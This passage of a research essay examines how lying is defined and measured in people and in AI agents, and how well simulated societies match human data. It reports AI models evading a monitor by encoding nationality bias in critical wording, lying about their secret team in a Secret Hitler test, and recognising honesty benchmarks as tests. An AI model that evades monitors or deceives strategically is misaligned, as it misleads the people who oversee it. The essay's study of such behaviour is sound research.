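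In a first experiment with 170 people, 78 percent of those who read this version said that Jacob lied or did not tell the truth. Turri and Turri suspected that these people were judging from Jacob's point of view, or using the word "lied" to express disapproval. They ran two more experiments, with 167 and 80 people, in which the answer options separated trying to lie from lying, and the results reversed. Wiegmann, Samland and Waldmann, in *Lying despite telling the truth* (2016), then repeated both experiments with one change. They added to each option that what Jacob said turned out to be true.

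| Choice offered | Share who said that Jacob lied |
|---|---|
| Yes or no | 78% |
| He tried to lie and succeeded, or he tried and failed | 5% |
| The same, with the added words | 72% |
| He actually lied, or he only thinks he lied | 10% |
| The same, with the added words | 81% |

Wiegmann and colleagues argue that people read "failed to tell a lie" as "failed to say something false". Once the options mentioned separately that the statement was true, people no longer needed the word "failed" to convey it. This explanation seems better, since the added words gave people no new facts about Jacob. The dispute continued in 2021, when Turri and Turri suggested that lying is a prototype concept, for which falsity is a central feature of the typical case. Chernak, Dietrich and colleagues (2021) go further and call falsity essential, citing a 1990 study by Strichartz and Burton. But in that study,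 mainly the youngest children judged by whether the statement was true, and about 70 percent of the 30 adults called a dishonest but true statement a lie.

The yes-or-no answers and Wiegmann and colleagues' results support Sakama and colleagues' formula for lying, which requires only that the speaker believe the statement false. The results with 5 and 10 percent support Caminada's version with the knowledge operator, which also requires the statement to be false. If lying is a prototype concept, neither formula is quite right, and a graded score would fit better than a yes-or-no label. A modeller can avoid choosing between the formulas by recording both what the speaker believed and whether the statement was true.

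Both sides agree that an honest mistake is not a lie. When Jacob sincerely gave the wrong address, only 8 percent accused him of lying. So a program that flags every false statement as a lie departs from ordinary usage on either view.

Whether misleading truths count as lies is less settled. Critics accused candidates in the 2016 US presidential election of lying when they used outdated statistics and oversimplifications that were not strictly false. John told Mary about his permanent job but not about his company's looming bankruptcy. Sakama and colleagues' logic classifies his statement as sincere, but if people generally use "lying" as those critics did, he lied to her.

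In a 2021 experiment by the philosopher Markus Kneer, participants were about as ready to say that a robot had lied as that a human had, and they attributed an intention to deceive to the robot. This favours applying the traditional definition to artificial agents, although it is evidence about how people use the word "lie", not about whether robots have intentions.

Philosophers disagree about how closely a definition of lying must match the everyday concept. Carson argues that moral questions about lying arise in everyday life, so anyone who departs from the everyday concept has to justify doing so. Harris replies that a concept should serve the theory that uses it. For a simulation, both can be right. Researchers may define whatever variable their model needs, but readers who learn that agents "lied" will understand the word in its ordinary sense, so a variable that doesn't match that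 sense needs another name.

### The labelling problem

To test a deception detector, researchers need examples already known to be deceptive or honest. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, a 2025 paper from Google DeepMind, argues that nobody yet has enough such examples for language models. The paper focuses mainly on strategic deception, in which a system tries to cause a false belief to achieve a goal. To label an example as strategic deception, a researcher must know what the model believed and what goal it was pursuing.

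Animals can mislead without a strategy. A stick insect's body fools predators whatever the insect does. A dog that has learned that whining at the door gets it into the garden may whine when it doesn't need to go out, without any idea of what its owner believes. A poker player, by contrast, bluffs because of what the opponent will think. One way to test whether the dog is also acting on what its owner believes is to see whether it gives up when the owner is plainly sceptical.

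A language model's behaviour may not show whether it intends to deceive. In one experiment, researchers trained a model to summarise loan applications and rewarded it for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe disfavoured applicants in more critical language, which the monitor missed. It may have planned to hide the favouritism, or it may only have acquired a habit of harsher wording.

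Researchers can usually guess what an animal wants, such as food or safety, and then infer its beliefs from its actions. They are unsure what a language model wants or believes. When a model only converses, its statements are its only actions, so researchers have little other evidence. If it says one thing now and the opposite later, neither statement is obviously the one it believes.

Changing a model's prompt to find out what it believes can also change the belief. The DeepMind researchers told Gemini, Google's model, that it was Qwen, Alibaba's model. Gemini kept claiming to be Qwen when questioned, and the researchers concluded that the prompt had probably changed what it believed about itself. Telling it to "pretend" to be Qwen had a different effect, which is evidence that it wasn't just following instructions the first time. A test that compared Gemini's claim with its usual answer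 would have recorded a lie.

Agents in a simulation offer better evidence than chatbots because they move, trade and vote as well as talk. If an agent tells the others that a room is safe but avoids it, its actions conflict with its words. Even then, the agent may have learned a habit that happens to mislead, so the researcher still has to change what the listener knows and see whether the agent's behaviour changes.

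### Role-play and permitted bluffs

Many tests of deception ask the model to play a role. In one scenario from MASK, a benchmark for honesty, the model plays a secret service agent guarding classified documents. After a security breach, the President asks whether everything is secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured him that it was, but it also wrote stage directions describing its own rigid posture and steady voice, so it seems to have been writing a scene. Actors and novelists say false things without lying, because they expect the audience to recognise the fiction.

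The DeepMind researchers also asked several models whether they would be likely to meet such prompts in real use, and the larger, newer models judged most of the MASK prompts unrealistic. This yes-or-no question might have made the models think about artificiality, so the researchers then asked Gemini what job the prompt's writer most likely had. For MASK prompts, Gemini often answered that the writer was an AI safety researcher, which it seldom did for prompts from real applications. Even so, recognising a test would not rule out deception, since a model could believe it was being tested and still try to mislead the testers.

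Games raise a further difficulty because their rules may allow players to make false statements. *The Secret Agenda* (DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) adapted Secret Hitler, a game in which members of a hidden team conceal their allegiance. Each model read an invented record of earlier rounds and learned that it was the secret leader of the Fascist team. The other players then demanded to know its side. A law in the game forbade lying, but the incoming president could pardon anyone who broke it. All 38 models lied about their side at least once.

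That headline result, like the share of sessions that contain a lie, depends partly on how many chances each model had to lie, since some models played only twice and others up to 30 times.

The case for calling these denials lies is that the player makes a statement that its instructions show to be false, and the statement helps only if somebody believes it. Permission to lie may excuse the lie, but it is still a lie. On this view, a denial in Secret Hitler differs from a large bet made as a bluff in poker. The bet is meant to create a false belief but doesn't state anything, so it is attempted deception without a lie.

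One argument against counting a Fascist's claim to be a Liberal as lying or deception is that everyone expects the claim, so nobody can take it as an assurance. If players on both sides always make it, it carries no information, just as the word "sound" carries none when dealers use it for every car. On Stokke's account of assertion, a player who knows that the others won't accept the claim may not be asserting it.

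This second argument works for the ritual claim "I'm a Liberal" but not for much else that players say. In games such as Among Us and The Traitors, players also give alibis and accuse one another, and the others vote based on what they hear. An impostor who invents an alibi wants the others to believe it. Such statements therefore seem to be lies under the traditional definition if the agent really has that aim, but they also seem to be poor evidence of how the agent would behave where lying is not part of the game.

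The Secret Agenda test is also a weaker case because the other players exist only in the invented record, so no hearer could form a false belief and nobody was deceived. Whether the model lied depends on whether it believed those players were real. DeLeeuw and colleagues avoid this question by using a definition that makes no assumptions about belief, but still call the result strategic lying.

### Scoring misrepresentation without intention

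One response to the labelling problem is to stop trying to measure intention. *ASSERT* (Fogliato, Palia and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for auditing AI systems and applies it to "conversational deception". Before scoring, the auditors assemble a "reference basis" of documents, tool outputs and scenario facts that will count as the truth. A system misrepresents something if it conveys a claim that conflicts with the reference basis, or presents a claim as more certain or better verified than the reference basis supports. The claim must also be material, meaning that correcting it would plausibly change what the user understands or decides.

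The method doesn't separate lies from honest errors, and Fogliato and colleagues don't claim that it does. Suppose that, according to the record, a plan's approval depends on a safety review. A system that tells the user "The plan is approved" without mentioning the condition misrepresents the record, whether it is lying, careless or confused. The method also catches bullshit, because a system that presents a guess as settled goes beyond the record. It doesn't cover clearly signalled fiction or role-play.

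In the main audit, a language model played the user in 120 six-turn conversations with GPT-5.5, and another judged each conversation on ten criteria. A conversation passed only if it met every criterion that applied. When GPT-5.5 was also the judge, 82 percent passed. Judging the same conversations again gave pass rates of 81 to 83 percent, and running new conversations from the same scenarios gave 82 to 87 percent, so the measure was fairly reliable.

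Changing the judge mattered much more. The table gives the percentage of conversations that passed.

| Judge | GPT-5.5's conversations | Opus 4.7's conversations | Grok 4.3's conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 82 | 64 | 50 |
| Opus 4.7 | 80 | 97 | 67 |
| Grok 4.3 | 95 | 99 | 97 |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 each gave their own conversations the highest pass rate, so which system ranks as most honest depends on the judge. Similar totals can also hide disagreement. The two judges passed 82 and 80 percent of GPT-5.5's 120 conversations, but both failed only 10 of the 36 that at least one of them failed. If they had failed 22 and 24 conversations at random, they would have had about 4 in common. Opus 4.7 was more likely to fail a system for giving in to pressure from the user, while GPT-5.5 was more likely to fail it for literal factual slips.

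A conversation fails if the judge fails it on any criterion, so each added criterion is another chance for a wrong failure, just as a longer session is more likely to contain at least one lie. If a judge wrongly failed each of ten criteria 2 percent of the time, and the errors were independent, it would wrongly fail 18 percent of conversations, which is also the failure rate in the main audit. A small error rate would therefore be enough to produce that many failures. This doesn't mean that the failures were false alarms, because Fogliato and colleagues did not measure the judge's error rate, and not every criterion applies to every conversation.

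### Looking for the mechanism

*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, a September 2026 preprint by the independent researcher Yakov Shkolnikov, instead keeps intention in the definition and considers what evidence would establish it. Shkolnikov imagines a machine that tosses one coin to decide whether to trade on inside information and another to decide whether to admit it. A quarter of the time, the machine trades and denies it. An audit against the trading record would correctly find a misrepresentation, but the machine did not deny the trade in order to mislead anyone.

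Shkolnikov describes four ways researchers can read too much into an output, and he tested them on two models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B.

One mistake is to assume that a model had already made a choice because it later reports one. When models were told to choose secretly from ten options and reply only "DONE", their later answers were spread across all ten. When the prompt had assigned them a secret choice, they gave that choice about 99.9 percent of the probability. The models could keep a secret they were given, but they had not made a choice when told to pick one themselves. A researcher who privately asks an agent whom it plans to attack therefore has to repeat the question.

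The second mistake is to assume that the answer a model gave was its most probable one. Language models usually draw each word at random from weighted candidates, so a less probable answer can still come out. Where the sampling rule allowed a false answer, about one response in five was false even though the true answer was more probable.

Third, a model may prefer a false answer for some reason other than that it misleads. To test this, Shkolnikov used a simulated trader that has acted on a secret tip and must report to its manager, Amy. In one version Amy doesn't know about the tip, and in the other she does. When Amy didn't know, the preference for concealing the tip was 33 percentage points higher for Gemma and 13 points higher for Qwen. This test is equivalent to the one with the sceptical dog owner, and evidence of this kind could distinguish a lie from a joke.

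However, the result is weaker than it looks. The differences were 59 and 25 points with positively worded questions, but only 8 and 1 with negatively worded ones. The sentence about Amy's knowledge also repeats the true answer, that the tip reached the trader before the news was public, and this reminder alone may have made the models more truthful. A researcher could check this by giving the same knowledge to an employee who never sees the report.

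The last mistake is to credit the model with inventing a deceptive strategy that the prompt or its training supplied. Gemma concealed the tip about 48 points less, and Qwen about 24 points less, when given a reason to hide it than when told outright to hide it. Shkolnikov concludes that no experiment has shown that a deceptive objective originated in a model. Where the objective came from matters for claims about models' goals, but less for whether they lie. A press secretary who lies on instructions is still lying, and Shkolnikov's definition of deceit allows the objective to come from outside.

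Someone deciding whether to rely on a system's answers needs to know how often they misrepresent the facts, which ASSERT can estimate by checking transcripts against the reference basis. A researcher who wants to claim that agents in a simulation lied needs something closer to Shkolnikov's tests, which require access to the model's probabilities and repeated runs with altered prompts. Neither approach gives a rate of lying, because ASSERT also counts misrepresentations that are not lies, and the causal tests so far show only what influences a model's preference in a few scenarios.

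### Whether automated judges apply the right concept

Most recent studies of lying agents use a language model to decide which statements were deceptive, and researchers usually check the model by comparing its labels with human ones. Pita (2026), in *Correct Codes for the Wrong Reasons?*, argues that agreement with human labels establishes reliability but not validity. The model may choose the same label as a person by relying on words that tend to accompany the concept, without checking for the features that define it.

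The evidence Pita collects comes from topics other than deception. In one study, ChatGPT and human raters scored transcripts of speed dates for romantic attraction. Their scores correlated at 0.21 to 0.35 with each other, but only at about 0.12 with whether the couple exchanged contact details. Both had treated negative words as a sign of rejection, although such words weakly predicted attraction in these conversations. People and models could likewise agree about deception because they share a mistaken idea of how liars talk.

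Errors can also depend on who is speaking. Four language models labelled 2,407 interviews with Rohingya refugees and their Bangladeshi hosts. For 10 of the 19 labels, the best model's errors varied with the characteristics of the interviewees. For one label, the errors could have created a difference between groups that was not in the interviews. A judge with a similar fault could make impostors seem more evasive than crewmates just because the two groups talk about different things.

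The wording of the instructions also matters. In studies of moral language, when researchers asked GPT-4 about each moral theme separately, it identified only about 15 percent of the comments that people had labelled as about authority. When they listed all the themes at once, it applied the authority label far too often.

Pita proposes splitting a concept into small questions, requiring the judge to quote the text that answers each one, and combining the answers by a stated rule. For lying, the questions might be whether the speaker asserted something, whether it believed the opposite, and whether it wanted the hearer to accept the claim. This would show where a judge went wrong, but transcripts often contain no evidence of what the speaker believed or wanted, and the method couldn't supply it. ASSERT already uses separate criteria and a stated rule, and its judges still disagreed. Pita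 has not yet published a full demonstration of the method.

Simulations allow a more direct test. A researcher could take a meeting from Among Us in which a player says she saw nothing in the storage room, and give the judge two versions of her private record. In one, she has just killed someone there, and in the other, she walked through an empty room. The transcript is identical in both cases, so a judge that gives them the same label is responding to how she talks rather than to whether she lied.

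## Whether simulated societies resemble real ones

A researcher could label every lie in a simulation correctly and still learn little about people, because the agents may lie far more often than people do or trust one another far less. Showing that a simulation resembles a real society requires evidence from outside the program, which much of modellers' testing does not use.

### From checking the program to predicting new data

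Suppose a modeller writes a program in which 100 agents pass on news, and each agent lies in 10 percent of its messages. The modeller first has to check that the program works as intended. With the lying rate set to 0, no message should contradict its sender's belief. At 10 percent, a run of 10,000 messages should contain about 1,000 lies, and the count from a correct program should fall outside 940 to 1,060 in only about one run in twenty. A program can pass both checks even if its agents behave unlike any real people.

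Sensitivity analysis means rerunning a program with different parameters to see which results change. If a third of the agents end up with a false belief when the lying rate is 10 percent, the modeller would also try 5 and 20 percent, and would vary how much the agents trust one another at the start. In Sarkadi and colleagues' public goods model, agents who both investigated and punished made up most of the population only when everyone reliably copied better strategies. Whether such agents could restore cooperation among people therefore depends on how reliably people copy better strategies.

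The modeller could calibrate the model by replacing the 10 percent with rates from a survey of how often people lie. But a calibrated model will usually match the data that went into it, so a harder test is to predict data that the modeller didn't use. Suppose the survey shows that most people told no lies yesterday and a few told many. One modeller assumes that a few people are habitual liars, while another assumes that everyone occasionally has a day when they lie a lot. Both models can match the survey, but the first predicts that most of yesterday's heavy liars will lie heavily again today, while the second predicts that they are no more likely to do so than anyone else.

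### How unevenly people lie

Serota, Levine and Boster (2010), in *The Prevalence of Lying in America*, asked roughly 1,000 American adults how many times they had lied in the past 24 hours. For each of five kinds of listener, from family to strangers, participants counted the lies they had told face to face and those they had told by other means. They reported an average of 1.65 lies, but 59.9 percent reported none, and 5.3 percent of the sample reported half of all the lies.

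The coin simulation and most of the network models give every agent the same inclination to lie. The table compares the survey's results with those expected if everyone lied at random at the same average rate of 1.65 lies a day.

| Lies in 24 hours | Survey | Identical people lying at random |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59.9% | 19.2% |
| One to five | 32.2% | 80.1% |
| Six or more | 7.9% | 0.7% |

Varying honesty among agents doesn't by itself reproduce how unevenly people lie. Kainz and colleagues gave their 50 agents honesty values evenly spaced from 0 to 1. If those agents all speak equally often, the most dishonest 5 percent tell about 10 percent of the lies, whereas a similar share of Serota and colleagues' sample told half.

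In a later study, about 630 people recorded their lies every day for three months. These records can separate habitual liars from people having a bad day, which one day's answers can't. According to HealthDay, three-quarters of participants consistently told zero to two lies a day, while about 6 percent averaged more than six. Stable differences between people accounted for about 58 percent of the variation, and day-to-day changes accounted for the other 42 percent. Both imagined modellers were therefore partly right. Lies made up about 7 percent of participants' communication.

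A modeller can't simply copy these figures into a program. Serota and colleagues told participants that most people count any intentional attempt to mislead as a lie, including a truth with essential details left out, so their count covers half-truths as well as lies. People may also forget their lies or prefer not to admit them. The share of people who report no lies also varies between surveys. *The Psychologist* gives 24.4 percent for a British sample questioned by a different method. The uneven distribution of lying across people seems more dependable than any particular rate, and Levine lists further studies of it in South Korea and Japan in *A Few Prolific Liars*.

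### Lying about a die

Experiments can measure lying without asking people to confess. In the most common design, participants roll a die in private, report the number and are paid more for higher numbers. Researchers can't tell whether a particular report is a lie, but they know how often each number should come up, so they can estimate how much the group exaggerated.

*Preferences for Truth-telling* (Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond, 2016) combined 90 studies of this type, with 44,390 participants in 47 countries. The average payment was 0.234 on a scale where 0 is the average payment to an honest group and 1 is the payment if everyone claims the top prize. For a die that pays $1 to $6, this corresponds to about $4.09 a person, compared with $3.50 if everyone were honest and $6 if everyone cared only about money. Stakes varied 500-fold across the studies with little effect on the result, and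 people who reported repeatedly tended to claim less.

In some evolutionary models, deception spreads whenever it has a higher payoff than honesty. Anyone who applies such a model to people has to explain why so many participants gave up money they could have taken without being caught. These results don't refute the models, which describe agents copying others who have done well, because the participants could not see who had profited from lying.

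Abeler and colleagues found eleven explanations that could all reproduce the pattern in the 90 studies. They then ran new experiments with more than 1,600 participants, which ruled out all but two. In both of the survivors, people want to be honest and also want to look honest. In the simple version that they calibrated, a person chooses the report with the highest value of:

payment − c (if the report is a lie) − r × (share of liars among people who make that report)

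Here c is the person's dislike of lying and r is their dislike of seeming to be a liar. One of the new experiments shows why the last term is needed. Participants drew either a winning or a losing ball from an urn. If 10 people in 100 draw a winning ball and 20 others falsely claim to have done so, two-thirds of the claims are lies, and anyone who claims a win looks suspicious. If 60 people draw a winning ball and 20 others lie, only a quarter of the claims are lies. When the researchers raised the proportion of winning draws from 10 to 60 percent, the share of losers who lied rose by almost 30 percentage points.

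A fixed probability of lying can't produce this change. In the Reputation Game Simulation, liars keep their messages close to what the hearer already thinks, but the plausibility of a lie doesn't affect whether they tell one. The calibrated formula reproduces the results of both the earlier studies and the new experiments. Matching existing data proves little, though, since all eleven explanations did so before the new experiments began.

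### Lying to someone who will act on it

Simulated agents usually send messages to other agents, so sender-receiver games are a closer comparison than die-roll tasks. In a typical experiment, the sender knows which of two options pays each player more and recommends one to a receiver who does not know. *The Truth About Lies*, by Gerlach, Teodorescu and Hertwig, reviews 565 experiments, including these games, die-roll and coin-flip tasks, and tasks in which people report how many puzzles they solved.

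In experiments that compared larger and smaller rewards, participants lied more when rewards were larger in sender-receiver games, but not in the other tasks. A modeller who relied only on die-roll tasks might therefore underestimate how much payoffs affect lying in conversation. Sender-receiver games can also undercount deception, because some senders tell the truth expecting the receiver to do the opposite of what they recommend, and these senders are counted as honest.

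Estimates of how many people lie also depend on the setting. Across all tasks, Gerlach and colleagues estimated that 49 percent of people lied in laboratories, 41 percent online or by telephone, and 26 percent in field experiments. The mix of tasks differed between settings. After statistical adjustments, people still lied more in laboratories than in field experiments, but about as much online or by telephone as in laboratories.

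In *Meaningless Means #3*, a post on the blog Data Colada, Joe, Leif and Uri (2023) object to averages of this kind. Gerlach and colleagues estimated that 30 percent of people lie in coin-flip tasks and 52 percent in die-roll tasks. But 48 of the 163 coin-flip results came from a single paper, in which people could lie to win a chocolate. Counting that paper once would raise the coin-flip figure to 35 percent. The die-roll figure has a different weakness, because Gerlach and colleagues calculated it from the number of people who reported the lowest outcome. In one study, 60 people each tossed a coin four times, and about four of them should have got no tails. None reported this, so they recorded that everybody had lied.

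Gerlach and colleagues accepted some corrections but replied that a gap of 20 points remained. They agreed that the averages reflect the experiments researchers happened to run. These averages combine groups such as nuns, students and people offered chocolate, so they don't describe any particular population. A modeller should therefore calibrate with a rate from an experiment that resembles the simulated situation.

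### How large a lie people tell

Many people who lie tell a smaller lie than they could. Lourenço, Maximiano and Zallot (2022), in *The effect of range of outcomes and magnitude of rewards on lying*, cite an early die study in which 39 percent of participants were honest, 20 percent lied as much as possible and 41 percent lied by a smaller amount. In their own experiment, when they replaced the six-sided die with a 20-sided one but kept the top prize at €5, nobody seemed to lie as much as possible.

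*Lying and Mistrust in the Continuous Deception Game* (Beck, 2024) measured both lying and mistrust, whereas a die-roll task has no listener who might disbelieve a high number. In the game, an adviser knows the best amount to invest and gains by overstating it, while an investor decides how far to trust the adviser's figure. Advisers overstated the amount by about 148 percent on average, but investors suspected an overstatement of only 56 percent. If both averages applied to one exchange in which the best amount was 100, the adviser would report 248 and the investor would believe the true figure was 248/1.56, or about 159. The investor would discount most of the exaggeration but still overestimate the best amount by about 59 percent.

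Beck's advisers seldom told the largest possible lie, because they correctly expected investors to discount such lies more heavily. Enßlin and colleagues' agents in the Reputation Game Simulation similarly believe surprising messages less. The Jason car sale fits less well, because Ivan either accepts an answer completely or believes the opposite.

The frequency and size of lies can also change separately. In *Dealing with Opportunism*, Beck (2021) asked some players of the same game to take an honesty oath. Those who still lied hardly reduced the size of their lies. The oath seemed to push people to choose between always telling the truth and accepting that they would lie. In the network model of Iñiguez and colleagues, by contrast, raising the honesty parameter moves every message closer to the speaker's opinion, so a more honest society tells smaller lies. A model based on Beck's results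 would need one parameter for whether an agent lies and another for the size of the lie.

### How readily people believe

Trust begins at 0.5 in both the coin simulation and the reputation game, but people seem to start higher. *Accuracy of deception judgments* (2006) combines results from 24,483 people who tried to distinguish lies from truths without training or special aids. They accepted 61 percent of the truths but recognised only 47 percent of the lies. If half the statements were lies, they would have judged 57 percent of all statements honest. Levine, one of Serota's co-authors, defines truth bias as the share of messages that people judge honest, and reports that it has always been above one half in his research.

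These experiments probably understate how trusting people are in ordinary conversation, because the participants know they are supposed to look for lies. Lies are also usually far more common in the experiments than in conversation. *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025) describes an even split between truths and lies as ubiquitous. If only 7 percent of statements are lies, as in the three-month diary study, a hearer who starts with a 0.5 probability that a statement is a lie is much too suspicious. That starting point is easier to defend in a game with a magician who may well be lying.

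Choosing a higher starting value is only part of the calibration. The trust rule in the coin simulation can be written more generally as:

trust = (true predictions + a) / (all predictions + a + b)

Trpin and colleagues set a and b to 1. A modeller who wanted trust to start at 0.9 could use a = 9 and b = 1, or a = 0.9 and b = 0.1. After three false predictions, trust would be 0.69 with the first pair and 0.23 with the second. Truth-bias experiments help the modeller choose the starting value, but the modeller needs other data on how quickly people lose trust after being deceived.

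The experiments also cast doubt on the realism of the blush in the reputation game, which always proves a lie. Human judgement is much weaker evidence of a lie. If 70 out of 1,000 statements are lies, a hearer as accurate as the average participant will suspect about 33 of the lies and 363 of the truths. A suspected statement then has about an 8 percent chance of being a lie, barely above the 7 percent chance for a statement picked at random.

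Sarkadi and colleagues built truth-default theory into their public goods model by making trust depend on the share of open defectors. But every run starts with 100 open defectors, so trust begins at 0 and the population has to acquire what the theory treats as the default. The credulous players in Trpin and colleagues' extra runs are closer to the human evidence, since their early trust is between 0.5 and 1.

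### Which models have faced outside data

The modellers in the network, reputation and evolutionary studies mostly chose their parameters themselves. Seier and colleagues used real social networks to set who talks to whom, but they did not calibrate the weight on conformity, which largely determines how often their agents lie.

Barrio and colleagues came closer to testing lying itself by comparing their agents' lying rate, about 53 percent, with a study of everyday lies. That rate is much higher than in the best-known diary study, in which, as Lourenço and colleagues report, students lied in one in three social interactions and other adults in one in five. Nearly half the agents rarely told prosocial lies, while about a fifth lied all the time. Nobody had programmed this unevenness, and it roughly resembles the human pattern, although the share of constant liars is far too high.

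Other modellers claim less. Enßlin and colleagues say that their numbers illustrate possible scenarios, and Trpin and colleagues offer their main finding as a hypothesis for experiments with people. Neither group set out to match data, so criticising them for not doing so would be unfair.

Uncalibrated models are still useful because they show what could follow from stated assumptions. In a society simulated by Kainz and colleagues, agents compared what they heard, but the most dishonest agent often ended with a reputation above 0.95. This counterexample is enough to refute the general claim that habitual liars must eventually get a bad reputation if the people around them compare what they hear, whether or not the simulated society resembles any real one. For the same reason, a modeller can use invented numbers to find gaps in an argument or to discover which quantities are worth measuring.

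Kainz and colleagues' simulations show that propagandists could succeed, but not how often they do in real communities, or even whether they usually do. Repeating the simulation thousands of times wouldn't help, because it would only make the consequences of the same assumptions more precise. A modeller can learn more about real communities without calibrating everything, by changing the assumptions that human data contradict. If the propagandist still succeeded when a few agents told half the lies, when everyone began by trusting, and when blushing never exposed a liar, the result would no longer depend on those assumptions. If the propagandist failed under one of these changes, the modeller would know which assumption had produced the original success.

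### Language models that have read about lying

Language-model agents seem to offer a way around these difficulties because they learn habits from human writing. But a population of them could lie about dice as often as people do without the simulation being realistic. Die-roll experiments have been popular since 2008, and the training data of a model trained on internet text probably includes descriptions of them. The model could therefore reproduce the human average because it recognises the experiment. Lin describes this as contamination, in which the test or a close paraphrase of it appears in the training data. The comparison is then like testing a calibrated model on the data used to calibrate it, except that nobody knows exactly which data those were.

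A better test would use a new task and human results collected after the model's training ended. The researcher would record the model's prediction before seeing what people did. Lin also argues that researchers can claim a model simulates people only if its results still match human results when the wording of the prompt, the design of the task and the human population used for comparison change. This standard is demanding, since trivial changes in format have shifted some models' accuracy on other tasks by as much as 76 percentage points.

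Researchers should compare whole distributions as well as averages. An average of 0.234 on Abeler and colleagues' scale could come from a population in which nearly a quarter of the agents always claim the top prize and the rest are honest, or from one in which every agent exaggerates slightly. Among humans, many people tell no lies on a given day and a few tell a dozen, but copies of a single model may well be too similar to reproduce that range. Lin warns that training models to give agreeable or socially desirable answers can make their answers to personality questions less varied. Their reports of lying might be similarly uniform.

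Evidence suggests that some language models judge what they are told differently from people. *Reasoning Isn't Enough* (2025) found that language models were more inclined than people to judge statements true, though this tendency was weaker in models trained to reason before answering. OpenAI's o4-mini and GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek's R1 did well at recognising truths and poorly at recognising lies. Newer models may behave differently. In a society of agents built on the tested models, false claims would probably spread more easily than among people, even if the agents lied as often as people do.

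If a simulation matched human behavior on new tasks, that would be good evidence that it can predict how people lie in similar situations, but weaker evidence about why they lie. A model might report a modest die roll because such reports are common in its training data, while a person might do so to avoid looking like a liar. A researcher could test between these explanations by repeating Abeler and colleagues' urn experiment in an unfamiliar form and checking whether the model lies more when a false claim looks less suspicious.

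Some researchers simulate language-model agents to learn how such agents will bargain or compete once companies deploy them. They need to compare these simulations with records of deployed agents doing similar work, rather than with human behavior, and repeat the comparison when a company replaces the model that runs its agents.
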